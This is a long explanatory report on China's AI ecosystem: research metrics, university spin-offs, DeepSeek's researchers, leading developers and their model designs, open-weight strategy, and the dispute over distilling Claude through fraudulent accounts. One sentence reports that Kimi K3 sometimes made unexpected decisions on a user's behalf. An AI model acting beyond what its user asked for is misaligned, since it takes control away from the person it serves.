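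Researchers tend to cite people they know and work they can easily find, which often means work from their own country. A country with many researchers therefore gains more citations from this habit than a country with few. Stanford HAI reports a strong home bias in AI patent citations in every country. American filings cite Chinese patents often, and much more often than Chinese filings cite American ones. American patents still have more citations in total, although many Chinese patents are recent and have had less time to be cited. Paper citations probably have a similar bias, but the patent figures don't measure its size.

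Incentives also affect how many papers researchers publish. For years, many Chinese universities tied promotions and cash bonuses to publications in indexed journals. In February 2020, the education and science ministries told universities to stop paying these bonuses and to rely less on paper counts. Departments may still rely heavily on those counts, especially where they need a simple way to compare candidates. Rewarding quantity encourages researchers to split one result into several papers, and each extra paper adds citations to colleagues' work.

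China's share of papers at the main AI conferences would be a better guide to its position in advanced research, but the AI Index reports attendance at these conferences and not which countries the papers came from. Its overall figure for China is a poor substitute, since 62.8% of AI publications in 2024 appeared in journals and only 23.8% at conferences of any kind. The choice of conferences would also matter, because computer vision had the greatest academic influence of the five AI subfields that Li and colleagues compared. A country that specialises in vision could therefore look stronger in citations than one that specialises in language.

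Paper counts also leave out a growing amount of company research. Companies wrote 19 of the 100 most-cited papers of 2022 but only six of those from 2024, though they still made nearly all the notable models. The gap is probably larger for American research than for Chinese, because companies write a larger share of American papers and the leading American developers publish few details about their models.

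The count of notable models also has a weakness, because Epoch's staff choose the entries by hand and keep adding to the list. The AI Index's printed chapter uses a version from February 2026, with 50 American and 30 Chinese models from 2025. The web version, Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, gives 59 and 35, probably from a later update. Both totals are nearly a fifth higher, but the ratio is still about 1.7 American models for each Chinese one.

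## How researchers and findings move into companies

A company can gain access to university research by hiring the people who did it, buying a share of the invention, paying for joint work or reading the published paper. In Chinese AI, the same professor may found a company, keep teaching and send students to the company.

### The main routes

Spin-offs are the best-known route. The speech company iFlytek grew out of the University of Science and Technology of China in 1999, and SenseTime out of a computer-vision laboratory in Hong Kong in 2014. Since 2015, Chinese law has let public universities keep the income from inventions that they license or exchange for shares. Unless the university has agreed other terms, at least half goes to the people behind the invention. A professor can therefore become a large shareholder while keeping a university post.

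Internships can move findings into companies faster. In February 2024, DeepSeek published a paper on mathematical reasoning whose three lead authors, doctoral students from Tsinghua and Peking University, had done the work as interns. Their training method makes a model write several answers to each problem and rewards each answer according to how far it scores above or below the group's average. Earlier methods needed a second model to estimate how good an answer should be, so the new one saved a lot of computing. DeepSeek used it a year later to train R1. According to *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025), two of the interns, Zhihong Shao and Qihao Zhu, were among R1's 18 core contributors.

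In a joint laboratory, the company usually provides money, data and a research problem, and the university provides staff and students. Alibaba and Zhejiang University, both in Hangzhou, set up a joint research institute in 2017. Announcements of such laboratories rarely include the budget or who will own the results, so the number of announcements is weak evidence of how much research gets done.

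Companies need no agreement to use open code. They can download BAAI's BGE search models, for example, without telling the academy. Foreign companies can do the same, so this route gives Chinese companies little advantage beyond knowing the developers.

### From a Tsinghua laboratory to the Hong Kong stock exchange

Zhipu used almost all of these routes. Members of Tsinghua's Knowledge Engineering Group founded it on 11 June 2019. Its early products organised facts into searchable networks. Liu Debing, now the chairman, controlled 49.38% of the shares, the largest block, through a partnership. Tang Jie, the Tsinghua professor who led much of the research, held 21.97%, and a fund with roots in the Chinese Academy of Sciences held 10.67%.

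Huakong Technology Transfer held another 11.99%. It probably held these shares for Tsinghua, since "Huakong" is short for Tsinghua Holdings, then the university's business arm. Zhipu, however, classes it as an independent third party. Five founders, including Tang and Liu, together directly held 27.97%. The ratio of their shares to Huakong's is almost exactly seven to three. This would make sense if Tsinghua had contributed technology and passed 70% of the resulting shares to the inventors, but the shareholdings alone can't prove it.

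BAAI seems to have received shares for its research too. In Zhipu's first funding round, a company named Innovation Zhiyuan (智源 is BAAI's Chinese name) contributed intellectual property valued at 20.37 million yuan for 5% of Zhipu. In August 2025, Innovation Zhiyuan sold just under a third of those shares for 80 million yuan. At that price, the original stake would have been worth about 255 million yuan, more than 12 times the intellectual property's original valuation.

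Tsinghua and Zhipu kept working together after the company was founded. Zhipu began developing its General Language Model (GLM) in 2020 and released a version with 10 billion parameters in 2021. The paper on GLM-130B, an open model released in August 2022, lists authors from Tsinghua and Zhipu. The chatbot ChatGLM followed in March 2023, along with a small version anyone could download. The team already had its own large language model when ChatGPT appeared, which helps explain how Zhipu could launch a chatbot only four months after OpenAI.

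Most of the state's direct investment in Zhipu came later. Technology companies such as Meituan, Ant and Tencent invested in 2023 and 2024, alongside venture funds. The last round before the listing ran from December 2024 to May 2025 and raised 4.38 billion yuan. At least 2.75 billion yuan, or 63%, came from funds that appear to be financed mainly by the local governments of two Beijing districts, one district each in Tianjin and Shanghai, and the city of Zhuhai. Investors already valued Zhipu at 20 billion yuan when that round began. Public money paid for much of the early research through the university and later for the expansion, while private investors took more of the risk in between.

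Zhipu listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026 at HK$116.20 a share. Conventus Law puts the proceeds at about HK$4.35 billion. Caixin Global's *Zhipu AI Seeks Up to $640 Million in Hong Kong IPO* (2025) gives proceeds of about HK$5 billion and a company valuation of HK$51.8 billion, both including an optional extra batch of shares. Zhipu planned to spend about 70% of the money on research into general-purpose models. It had lost $329 million in the first half of 2025 on revenue of $27.3 million.

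The company kept its links with Tsinghua after the listing. etnet's *Company Information* lists Li Juanzi, a Tsinghua professor, as a non-executive director, and puts Liu's holding at 20.82%. The Beijing government's *'Global LLM First–Mover' Goes to Beijing* (2026) presents the listing as proof of the city's lead in large models. Beijing officials have some claim to credit, since the city's districts invested and the main university is there, but so do officials in Tianjin, Shanghai and Zhuhai.

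Zhipu's market value passed HK$1 trillion on 22 June 2026, after the release of GLM-5.2 (Feng, 2026, *Zhipu AI market cap tops HK$1 trillion after GLM-5.2 release*). That was about 19 times its value at the listing. The company had announced plans to raise up to 15 billion yuan in Shanghai (Lee, *Listed less than half a year, Knowledge Atlas seeks A-share return*). If Tang had kept his whole founding stake, later share issues would have reduced it to about 5%, worth around HK$50 billion that day. Few professors anywhere can expect a reward on that scale, though he couldn't have sold the stake yet because existing shareholders had to wait a year.

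Moonshot AI also has roots at Tsinghua, but through its people rather than a laboratory's technology. Its founder, Yang Zhilin, studied there under Tang, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States and co-wrote the first GLM paper. He started Moonshot in 2023 with former classmates and private investors. Someone searching for university shareholdings would find Zhipu's link to Tsinghua but could miss Moonshot's.

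### Papers that companies and universities write together

Joint papers are one way to measure these links across many organisations. In *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, Yamauchi and Katsurai (2024) analysed 20,549 papers from two leading conferences, AAAI and IJCAI, between 2010 and 2023. Databases often omit conference papers or their authors' employers, so the researchers extracted affiliations from the papers themselves. They used software to classify the institutions as companies or academic bodies, and checked 1,842 doubtful cases by hand.

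They found 1,919 papers, about 9%, with both company and academic affiliations. These organisations appeared most often:

| Company | Joint papers | University | Joint papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Research Asia | 612 | Zhejiang University | 321 |
| Alibaba | 544 | Tsinghua University | 303 |
| Microsoft's other laboratories | 407 | Peking University | 265 |
| Tencent | 203 | University of Science and Technology of China | 234 |
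| Meta | 98 | University of Chinese Academy of Sciences | 207 |

The leading company laboratory in China, Microsoft Research Asia in Beijing, belonged to an American company. It worked mostly with Tsinghua and Peking University, while Alibaba worked closely with Zhejiang University in Hangzhou, where Alibaba is based. Being in the same city evidently helps companies and universities work together. Alibaba published more joint papers than Microsoft's laboratory in 2019 and 2021, but the laboratory led again in 2023, with 101 papers to Alibaba's 61.

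Eight of the ten leading universities are Chinese. Yamauchi and Katsurai give the number as nine because they include Nanyang Technological University, which is in Singapore. They also suggest that China may have overtaken the United States, which an earlier study of 2009–12 had found ahead in this kind of collaboration. Their evidence is too weak to show this, because a country with more papers will tend to have more joint ones. A fair comparison would use the share of each country's papers that are joint.

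Since 2012, university researchers have been first authors of about 80% of the joint papers, which Yamauchi and Katsurai take as a sign that universities lead the work. But a doctoral student on an internship may use the company's data and computers and still list the university first. A paper also counts as joint if a single student lists both the university and the company. The 80% figure could therefore reflect professors leading projects with some company help, or companies bringing in students to work on company projects.

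Joint papers peaked around 2020 and 2021, but the data stop before most of the growth in Chinese language models. More recent evidence, such as Tsinghua's work with outside partners on notable models in 2025, is indirect. Companies may be working with universities as much as before but publishing less of what they find.

### Who DeepSeek's researchers are

After DeepSeek released R1, many people wanted to know whether the model's developers had trained in China or the United States. Zegart and Johnston searched OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research publications, for the 223 people credited on five DeepSeek papers. They found profiles for 211 and past employers or universities for 201. In June 2026 the Hoover Institution published their update, which adds two papers, including the one on DeepSeek's V4 model.

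| | First study, 2025 | Update, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Ever at an American institution | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |
| Median citations per author | 249 | 681 |

More than half of the authors with known affiliations had worked or studied only in China, which is strong evidence that a Chinese company can build a frontier team mainly from people trained at home. The trend is less clear. The update treats China's independence from American training as a growing problem for the United States, but the share of authors with American experience rose from 24% to 30%. The update has no affiliations for 85 authors, so the share of all authors who had worked or studied only in China could be anywhere from 41% to 65%.

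Zegart and Johnston also dispute the idea that DeepSeek relied on inexperienced researchers. The 31 people who worked on all five papers had a median of 501 citations, compared with 338 for OpenAI's 265 o1 authors. But this compares DeepSeek's core group with OpenAI's whole team, and DeepSeek's full group had a median of 249. The rise to 681 a year later partly comes from other researchers citing DeepSeek's own papers, so it doesn't show that the company hired more experienced people.

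The choice of papers also affects the results. The first study treats its five papers as all of DeepSeek's published research, but the company had published others, including the interns' paper on mathematical reasoning. A count of everyone credited also includes people who labelled data or worked on business and compliance.

### When two researchers share a name

Many different Chinese names are spelled the same in the Latin alphabet, so catalogues often merge several people into one. Li and colleagues point to an OpenAlex profile for "Xiaohong Chen" with 19,030 publications, far more than one person could write. Augustyn reported a profile that seemed to combine an author with a biomedical researcher in *Significant errors in author information* (2026). In *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark* (2025), Chinese authors made up 69% of the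 31,906 cases that needed further checks to confirm the author's identity.

Catalogues also make the opposite mistake of splitting one career between several profiles. *Bridging the Language Gap in Scholarly Data I* (2026) tests a new method for matching papers to authors. None of its matches was wrong when names were in Chinese characters, but about 5% were wrong when names were romanised. The method missed nearly a fifth of the true matches in both cases, and older methods missed more.

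The DeepSeek study shows signs of merged profiles. Its list of the authors' American institutions includes Pfizer, Amgen, a children's hospital, a cancer centre and ORCID, an organisation that issues identity numbers to researchers. The study also describes Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, as having moved repeatedly between China and the United States. According to published accounts, he studied at Zhejiang University and then ran a hedge fund in Hangzhou, so the career described is probably someone else's.

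Merging profiles makes people look more international than they are, so it may hide some home-trained researchers. Splitting a profile can hide a period abroad. Tracing careers through publications can do the same, since a student who took a master's degree in London without publishing would leave no record there. These errors push the home-only share in different directions, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

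Merging could also distort the finding that DeepSeek authors with American experience are the most accomplished, with an average of 4,108 citations in the update. A merged profile combines two people's employers and citations, so it tends to show both more American experience and more citations. Checking the 80 profiles by hand against CVs would resolve much of this uncertainty.

### Where leading researchers train, work and return

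Studies of conference authors cover researchers at many employers, not only DeepSeek. MacroPolo, a former research group at the Paulson Institute in Chicago, studied researchers whose papers were accepted in 2022 by NeurIPS, another leading AI conference. It estimated that 47% had earned their first degree in China, but only 28% worked there, while 42% worked in the United States. In 2019 the figures for China were 29% and 11%. China was therefore training more of these researchers and employing a larger share of those it trained.

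A first degree is a useful guide to where someone trained, but a poor one to nationality. Using it to infer nationality counts an American citizen who studied at Peking University as Chinese and misses a Shanghai teenager who went straight to Stanford. Surnames are a worse guide because they can't distinguish a student from Wuhan from an engineer born in California or Singapore, and "Lee" may be Chinese, Korean or English. *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest* (Simon, 2026) cites older research on American inventors that inferred ethnicity from names. That method may suit a study of immigration over several generations, but it is little help in identifying who might move to China.

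The Economist adds that NeurIPS papers may overstate China's share of top researchers. Chinese academics often need conference papers for promotion, and Chinese companies that release open models have more reason to publish, while many leading Americans work in secretive laboratories. Chinese researchers are prominent in those laboratories too. When Meta announced its "superintelligence lab" in June 2025, half the staff were from China, according to a leaked list.

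The Hoover update reports that 70.3% of DeepSeek authors who had worked in more than one country ended up in China. This figure can't be used as a rate of return from the United States because the sample consists of people who wrote papers for a Chinese company, which excludes almost everyone who settled in America. The numbers are also small, as only 13 authors had spent five years or more in the United States.

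A better test is to follow researchers in America over time. Matt Sheehan and a colleague at the Carnegie Endowment tracked 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who had worked at American institutions in 2019, and found in 2025 that 87 were still at American institutions. The result covers one group and predates the surge in Chinese AI share prices, which may lead more people to return. Still, it suggests that Chinese companies have grown mostly by hiring people who never settled abroad.

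### State education or company ambition?

One explanation for this domestic supply is decades of state spending on universities. In the first DeepSeek study, 98% of authors had a link to a Chinese institution. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and its institutes accounted for 53 of the 211, Peking University for 21 and Tsinghua for 16. Most of this network is public, and no technology company could have built it alone. The AI degrees that the government approved in 2019 came too late to explain DeepSeek's early success, since their first students graduated only in 2023, the year the company was founded. Older investment in mathematics and computer science deserves more of the credit.

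Zegart and Johnston go further and describe study abroad as a "strategic national investment" by China. Their data can't support this, because a list of past employers doesn't show who paid for a degree or whether the graduate returned to serve the country, take a better job or care for ageing parents.

The other explanation is that companies gave graduates a reason to stay. Chinese universities were producing excellent AI researchers in the 2010s, but many left for the United States. By the 2020s, Chinese companies could offer high pay, shares and the chance to train large models. In a 2024 interview with the business outlet 暗涌 (Waves), Liang said he hired mainly new graduates, doctoral interns and people a few years out of university, and let them use the company's chips without asking for approval. Employers often describe themselves favorably in interviews, but the interns' contribution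 to R1 suggests that DeepSeek did give young researchers important work.

Liang also said in the interview that nobody on DeepSeek's V2 team had come back from overseas. The Hoover researchers found foreign affiliations for half of the core authors with known careers, all of whom had worked on V2. Liang may have meant only that nobody was recruited from abroad, or the catalogue may list other people's careers under some of the authors' names.

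The size of the talent pool owes more to state education than to company pay, since training a researcher takes about ten years and most of these companies are younger than that. Pay and freedom better explain why graduates now choose DeepSeek over a university post or a job in California. Some may also stay in China because of American visa rules and Chinese limits on travel, rather than because they prefer the employer.

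## Private companies and the models they release

Private internet platforms and start-ups train most of China's well-known language models. Platforms such as Alibaba and Tencent pay for AI research with profits from older businesses, while start-ups such as DeepSeek and Moonshot depend mainly on investors. A platform can earn money from a model indirectly, for example by renting out more cloud computing, but a start-up has to sell access to the model or convince investors that it will be able to later.

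### Eight developers

| Company | Main source of money | Research emphasis | How it earns from AI | Leading model, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Online retail and cloud | Open models in many sizes | Cloud services | Qwen family |
| ByteDance | Advertising in its apps | Chat, office work, video | Apps and cloud services | Doubao 2.1 family |
| Tencent | Games and social media | Games and 3D | Features in its own products | Hunyuan family |
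| Baidu | Search advertising | Search and self-driving cars | Search and cloud services | ERNIE family |
| DeepSeek | A hedge fund, then outside investors | Efficient designs, reasoning, agents | Paid access for developers | V4-Pro, V4.1-Flash |
| Moonshot | Private and state investors | Long texts, coding, agents | Subscriptions and paid access | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Zhipu | Investors and a stock-market listing | Coding | Paid access and installations for clients | GLM-5.3 |
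| MiniMax | Investors and a stock-market listing | Low-cost agents | Consumer apps and paid access | MiniMax-M3 |

Alibaba gives away many Qwen models and earns money when customers run them on its cloud. Apple is also a customer and will build Qwen into Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, according to China Securities Journal. ByteDance keeps its main Doubao models closed and puts them into its own apps. *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026) reported that ByteDance added Doubao 2.1 Lite to its office product in October 2026.

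The smaller listed companies are strong in particular areas. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on another developer's open models, compares them with GLM-5.2 and MiniMax-M3, two leading open-weight models. GLM-5.2 was far ahead of the other open-weight models on CritPt, a test of advanced scientific problem-solving, and MiniMax-M3 was the best of them at not making up answers.

### How DeepSeek and Moonshot choose what to work on

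The two best-known start-ups, DeepSeek and Moonshot, approach research differently. *杨植麟的 Taste，梁文锋的克制* (李, 2026) reports that Liang Wenfeng told investors at a closed meeting in May 2026 that DeepSeek's path to general AI was step-by-step reasoning, agents and continual learning. He ruled out dedicated work on 3D or video generation and described products as by-products of the research. Moonshot's Yang Zhilin ties research more closely to products. As a researcher, he had worked on models for long texts, and Moonshot's first chatbot, released in October 2023, let users upload whole papers and financial reports.

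Moonshot's early focus on long texts delayed its work on reasoning. Flood Sung, a Moonshot researcher, wrote in 2025 that the team had seen the promise of long chains of reasoning early on, but put long texts first because reasoning used so many tokens. Moonshot gave reasoning a higher priority only after OpenAI released o1 in September 2024. It also spent more than 100 million yuan on advertising in at least one month that autumn, according to someone who had seen an internal review. Many of the new users collected their free credits and left. R1 then attracted far more attention with almost no advertising, and Moonshot cut back its marketing plans. By the end of 2025, Yang was telling staff that the company would concentrate on agents and no longer chase total user numbers.

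DeepSeek has moved towards products. It set up a product department in October 2026 under Cui Tianyi, who had spent almost nine years at the trading firm Jane Street. The company says its agent software, Harness, had 1.54 million daily users on 4 November. 李 points out that product work and basic research may now compete for the same engineers.

### How DeepSeek's models work

In an ordinary language model, every token (a word or piece of a word) passes through every part of the network. DeepSeek's models, like Intern-S1-Pro, use a mixture-of-experts design, which splits much of each layer into many small networks called experts. For each token, the model goes through these steps:

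1. A component called a router gives each expert a score for the token.
2. The few experts with the highest scores process the token, along with a shared expert that processes every token.
3. The layer combines their results, giving more weight to experts with higher scores.
4. The next layer repeats the process with its own experts.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on DeepSeek's main model family of that year, reports that the larger version has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion, or about 3%, are active for each token. This saves computation but not memory, because the next token may need different experts. A router can also send most tokens to a few experts, leaving the chips that hold the others idle. DeepSeek corrects this during training by adjusting the router's scores to favour underused experts.

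Attention is the part of the network that relates each token to earlier ones. To avoid repeating work, the model keeps a key-value cache, which holds a set of numbers for every token already processed. The cache grows in proportion to the length of the text, and the number of comparisons between tokens grows with the square of that length. A text ten times as long therefore needs ten times the memory for the cache and about a hundred times as many comparisons.

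In 2024, DeepSeek-V2 shrank the cache entry for each token. V4 also merges the entries of neighbouring tokens. Some layers merge small groups and use only the most relevant merged entries, while others merge much larger groups and use all of them. With a million tokens of text, the larger V4 model needs 27% of the computation per token and 10% of the cache that DeepSeek-V3.2 needed.

V4 also changes how information passes between layers, using several parallel streams that the network mixes at each layer. Unrestricted mixing can amplify the values in the streams until training becomes unstable, so DeepSeek requires the mixing weights to be non-negative and each row and column of the weight matrix to add up to one. Each new stream is then a weighted average of the old ones, so repeated mixing can't amplify the values.

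### Learning from answers that a computer can check

R1 learned to reason largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task and training makes its successful behaviour more likely. A program checks the model's final answers to mathematics problems against the correct ones and runs its code on a set of tests, so people don't have to write out the reasoning for the model to copy.

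The training method developed by DeepSeek's interns scores each answer against the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose the model writes eight answers to a problem and two are right. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the steps in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. If all eight are right, or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The problems therefore have to be ones the model solves sometimes but not always.

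Many useful tasks, such as writing a good report, have no simple check, so for V4 DeepSeek used other models as judges, each with its own criteria for success. DeepSeek also distilled from its own models. It trained separate specialists for areas such as mathematics, coding and agent work, then combined their skills in one model. That model wrote its own answers, and training moved its word choices towards those the specialists would have made.

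### The cost of a run and the cost of research

The famous figure of about $6 million comes from DeepSeek's 2024 report on V3, the model on which R1 was built. DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million. According to the report, this covers only the official training run, not earlier research and experiments. The figure also excludes salaries and the price of buying the chips. DeepSeek later put the extra training that turned V3 into R1 at about $294,000.

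The main training run for the larger V4 model would have cost roughly $16 million at V3's cost per calculation. The computation needed is approximately proportional to the number of active parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens. V3 had 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, while V4 had 49 billion and 33 trillion, so it needed about three times as much computation. The estimate ignores differences in efficiency and all the later specialist training.

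Total research spending must be far higher. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that DeepSeek's servers alone had cost about $1.6 billion. A company that could build a frontier model for $16 million would have little reason to raise about $15 billion in a single funding round. The small figure is useful for comparing the efficiency of two training runs, but not for estimating how much money a new competitor would need.

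### What Kimi K3 added

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), describes a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for each token. *Kimi K2* (2025) described a model with 1 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active. K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts (1.8%) for each token, but 3.7% of its parameters are active because some parts of the network process every token.

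K3 reduces the memory needed for attention differently from V4. Most of its layers keep a fixed-size summary that the model updates and partly erases as it reads, so the memory and computation needed for each new token in those layers don't grow with the length of the text. The summary can lose details, however. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) objects that Moonshot reported test scores at a million tokens but no measurements of the mechanism's behavior. The scores are evidence that the whole model works on long texts, but they can't show how much the new attention mechanism contributes.

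Moonshot estimates that its changes to design, data and training made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning computing power into ability. Kimi (2026), the launch post, acknowledges that K3 trailed the best American models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and sometimes made unexpected decisions on a user's behalf. Late in development, an early version of K3 did most of the team's work on optimising kernels, the low-level programs that run on AI chips.

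K3 was also expensive by Chinese standards, at $15 per million output tokens, compared with $2.19 for R1 at its launch. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) stresses that Moonshot did not sell K3 as a cheap substitute for American models. In October, Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, which has the same base but received much more reinforcement learning, according to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). The output price fell to $10, half that of Claude Opus 5.5, as Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) notes.

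Moonshot advertised K3.1 Pro's skill at 3D design, but developers soon pointed out that some of the more complex examples relied on a separate 3D model. Moonshot did not explain the tools until five days after the launch, in a tutorial. Using outside tools well is a real ability in an agent, but it is different from producing the 3D object directly.

DeepSeek has opted for smaller models. V4.1-Flash, released in September, has 552 billion parameters, about a fifth as many as K3. DeepSeek reported that the model beat K3 and GLM-5.3 on several coding and agent tests, according to China Economic Review's *DeepSeek launches smaller but faster AI model* (2026). DeepSeek also said that an October update finished tasks faster and with shorter answers, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Pushes Out Updated AI Model It Says is Faster, Leaner* (2026).

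### Why companies publish their weights

Chinese companies benefit in several ways from giving away models that are expensive to develop, including through a better reputation, which helps them recruit. Liang said in 2024 that publishing research earned engineers respect and made a company more attractive to talented people. He gained a worldwide reputation from R1 with almost no marketing budget.

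Outside developers also improve the products. A Moonshot employee told 李 that less than a week after K3's launch, one developer had used it to write usable low-level chip code without the company's involvement. Willison (2026) reports in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that soon after Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, seven providers on the model marketplace OpenRouter were offering K3, most of them at Moonshot's own price.

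Many foreign companies don't want to send their data to a Chinese server, and some aren't allowed to. With open weights, they can run the model themselves or rent it from an American company such as NVIDIA, which hosts K3. American developers have also built products on Chinese open models, as Hsiao (2026) reported in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*. The original developer may earn nothing from such use, but it probably wouldn't have won those customers with a closed model.

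Companies that publish their models' weights can also gain official approval. The Beijing city government promoted Moonshot's K3 in Beijing Fabu's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM*. The praise came too late to explain Moonshot's strategy, but it may encourage other companies to publish their weights.

### Who uses the models

Global Times puts worldwide downloads of Chinese open models above 10 billion. This figure doesn't measure the number of users, because automated systems often download the same files repeatedly, and one company may download a model once and serve it to millions of people.

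OpenRouter counts the tokens that models process. Xiaomi's MiMo series accounted for nearly a fifth of the total within a year of its launch, according to *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026). LongCat 2.0, from the food-delivery company Meituan, reached the top three in June 2026. These figures show that developers who can easily switch models often choose Chinese ones. But OpenRouter misses most of the work that large companies do through direct contracts, and its users are probably more sensitive to price than most.

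Most people also lack the hardware to run the largest open models. The weights of Moonshot's K3 take up 1.56 terabytes, and the company recommends at least 64 AI chips working together. Small companies usually have to use a hosting provider, though they can choose which one.

### Signs of a retreat

Moonshot's licences have become stricter. K2's licence required only the largest commercial products to display the model's name. K3's requires a business that hosts the model to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot once its corporate group's revenue passes $20 million in 12 months. Moonshot also put K3.1 Pro on sale about two weeks before publishing its weights, a release that TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed on 5 November.

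Before that release, Moonshot weakened the model's ability to carry out cyber attacks, partly by removing hacking data from its training, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). This makes sense for an open model, since a developer can't withdraw weights that thousands of people have copied. But someone with enough chips and suitable data could train some of the ability back in.

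DeepSeek has moved in the opposite direction. It released V4.1-Flash under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. In October it also published DeepInfer, the software it uses to run its models. In *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, Brand and Lambert (2026) report this release and consider it the first time a leading laboratory has shared such tools. Xiaomi published some of the environments in which it trained its latest model, which is also rare for a model of that size. Developers had therefore not generally retreated to closed models by late 2026. The clearest change is that some want a share of the money that others make from hosting their models.

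### The distillation dispute

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their models on Claude's answers. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and it described resellers who spread requests over thousands of accounts to get round the ban. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives these details:

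| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What the requests sought | Evidence for who sent them |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, inoffensive answers to politically sensitive questions | Account data traced to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, computer use, vision | Account data matching senior staff's public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding and use of tools | Account data, and timing that matched its product plans |

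When Anthropic released a new model during the MiniMax campaign, nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to it within 24 hours. This is strong evidence of an organised effort, because ordinary customers seldom switch together so quickly. However, Anthropic didn't publish the records, so outsiders can't check who was behind the accounts. Anthropic also competes with these companies and used the accusations to argue for chip export controls it already supported.

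More accusations followed in June, when Anthropic named operators linked to Alibaba in a letter seen by Reuters and called their campaign the largest it knew of. In July the White House technology official Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, as Chow (2026) reported in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*. On 8 September the National Security Agency and other US agencies named six Chinese companies in an advisory, and Anthropic has attributed campaigns to seven laboratories, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). At the end of September OpenAI also accused Moonshot, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

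DeepSeek answered an earlier accusation from OpenAI in the version of the R1 paper that *Nature* published in 2025. It denied deliberately training on OpenAI's outputs but accepted that web pages in its data contained text from OpenAI's models. That reply doesn't cover the accounts Anthropic described later. Alibaba did not answer a request for comment from Global Times before the newspaper published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). In that article, Tian Feng, formerly of SenseTime, called distillation a common industry technique and the accusations an attempt to hold China back. Researchers interviewed for *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) said the claims about K3 lacked evidence and pointed to the model's technical innovations.

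Anthropic agrees with Tian that distillation is common, so the dispute is about permission. An American company that builds on published Chinese weights is using what the developer chose to give away, while Claude's terms of service forbid what Anthropic described. It is less clear whether breaking those terms legally amounts to theft.

American countermeasures have so far been mostly technical. Anthropic has built systems to detect suspicious patterns of requests, tightened checks on new accounts and begun sharing information with other developers and the authorities. It is also working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training. In October the Department of Homeland Security restricted DeepSeek and its models in federal civilian procurement. This may reduce DeepSeek's sales, but it does not prevent distillation. Brand and Lambert note that the order's effect on American models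 developed with DeepSeek's help is unclear, which could matter for Nvidia's Nemotron series.

Distillation could explain more of the performance of some Chinese models than of others. Anthropic attributed 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek. Even at 10,000 tokens each, these would total 1.5 billion tokens, less than 0.005% of V4's main training data. But developers use distilled answers mostly in later training, where small amounts can make a large difference. DeepSeek greatly improved several small models with about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by R1. Anthropic attributed less than a fifth as many exchanges to DeepSeek, about four times as many to Moonshot and about 16 times as many to MiniMax.

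Jernite and colleagues' argument that the accused developers had only minimal access is therefore convincing for DeepSeek but much weaker for MiniMax. Distillation may well have helped Moonshot and MiniMax with coding and agent work, the skills the requests targeted. It can't explain the savings in attention memory or the ability to train a model with trillions of parameters, since Claude's answers don't reveal how to achieve either. To measure the effect properly, a developer would have to train the same model with and without the disputed data and publish both results.

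### Many laboratories or a few champions?

Gul argues that China is harder to beat than a country with a few leading companies because it has many capable developers. If one or two fail, others can take their place, and a strong model may come from an unexpected company. Gul's most striking example is Meituan, because it trained LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese chips.

The lead among Chinese open models changes quickly. On 20 October 2026, Brand and Lambert listed a Xiaomi model as the top open model in Artificial Analysis's ranking. Three days later, K3.1 Pro scored higher than every model in that ranking except Claude Opus 5.5. Chinese developers also learn from one another's publications, so a good idea can stay in use even if the company that had it fails. V4 uses a training technique that Moonshot helped adapt for large models, and K3 uses a form of the compressed attention that DeepSeek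 introduced in V2.

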